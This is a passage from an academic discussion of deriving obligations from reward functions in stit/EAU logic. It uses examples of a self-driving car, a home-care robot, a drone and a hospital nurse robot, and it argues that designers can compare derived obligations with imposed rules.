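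The defence is convincing within its scope, but it means that a derived obligation gives nobody a reason to comply with it. Obligations derived from a badly chosen reward are as valid in the logic as those derived from a good one. EAU is ethically neutral about which outcomes are valuable, but it assumes that a single number represents the value of each history and that the best action is the one with the highest average value. This makes absolute prohibitions hard to express. Suppose a crash lowers a history's value by 1,000,000 and a faster route raises it by 1. The car ought to take the faster route whenever this adds less than one in a million to its crash risk. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

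Makarova and Abbas also raise a theoretical difficulty. They imagine a home-care robot that is rewarded for quickly finishing three tasks: reminding a person to take medication, helping with the shower and preparing breakfast. By social expectation, however, breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. To derive these expectations from utility, a designer must assign the highest values to the right histories. If step-by-step rewards can't do this, the designer needs another criterion for the best histories, most naturally stated as a logical formula. But the formula then determines the utility that was supposed to determine the obligation. Makarova and Abbas observe that this circularity seems to make the utility unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of obligation in stit logic.

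Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) likewise took the drone's obligation to avoid the playground from a source other than its rewards. Such an obligation has authority because stakeholders have decided what risk they will accept.

Derived and imposed obligations are therefore answers to different questions, and a designer can use one to test the other. If a hospital requires the nurse robot not to speed, an ordinary check shows whether the rewards produce that obligation. Extraction is more useful for behaviour that the hospital's rules don't mention. If the search finds that the robot ought to leave each patient within a minute, the hospital can allow this, change the rewards or add a rule. The four students scored formulas only on how interesting they were, without a list of rules for comparison. A search that prioritized obligations that contradicted a stated rule, or that no rule covered, would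 need less guidance from human scores.
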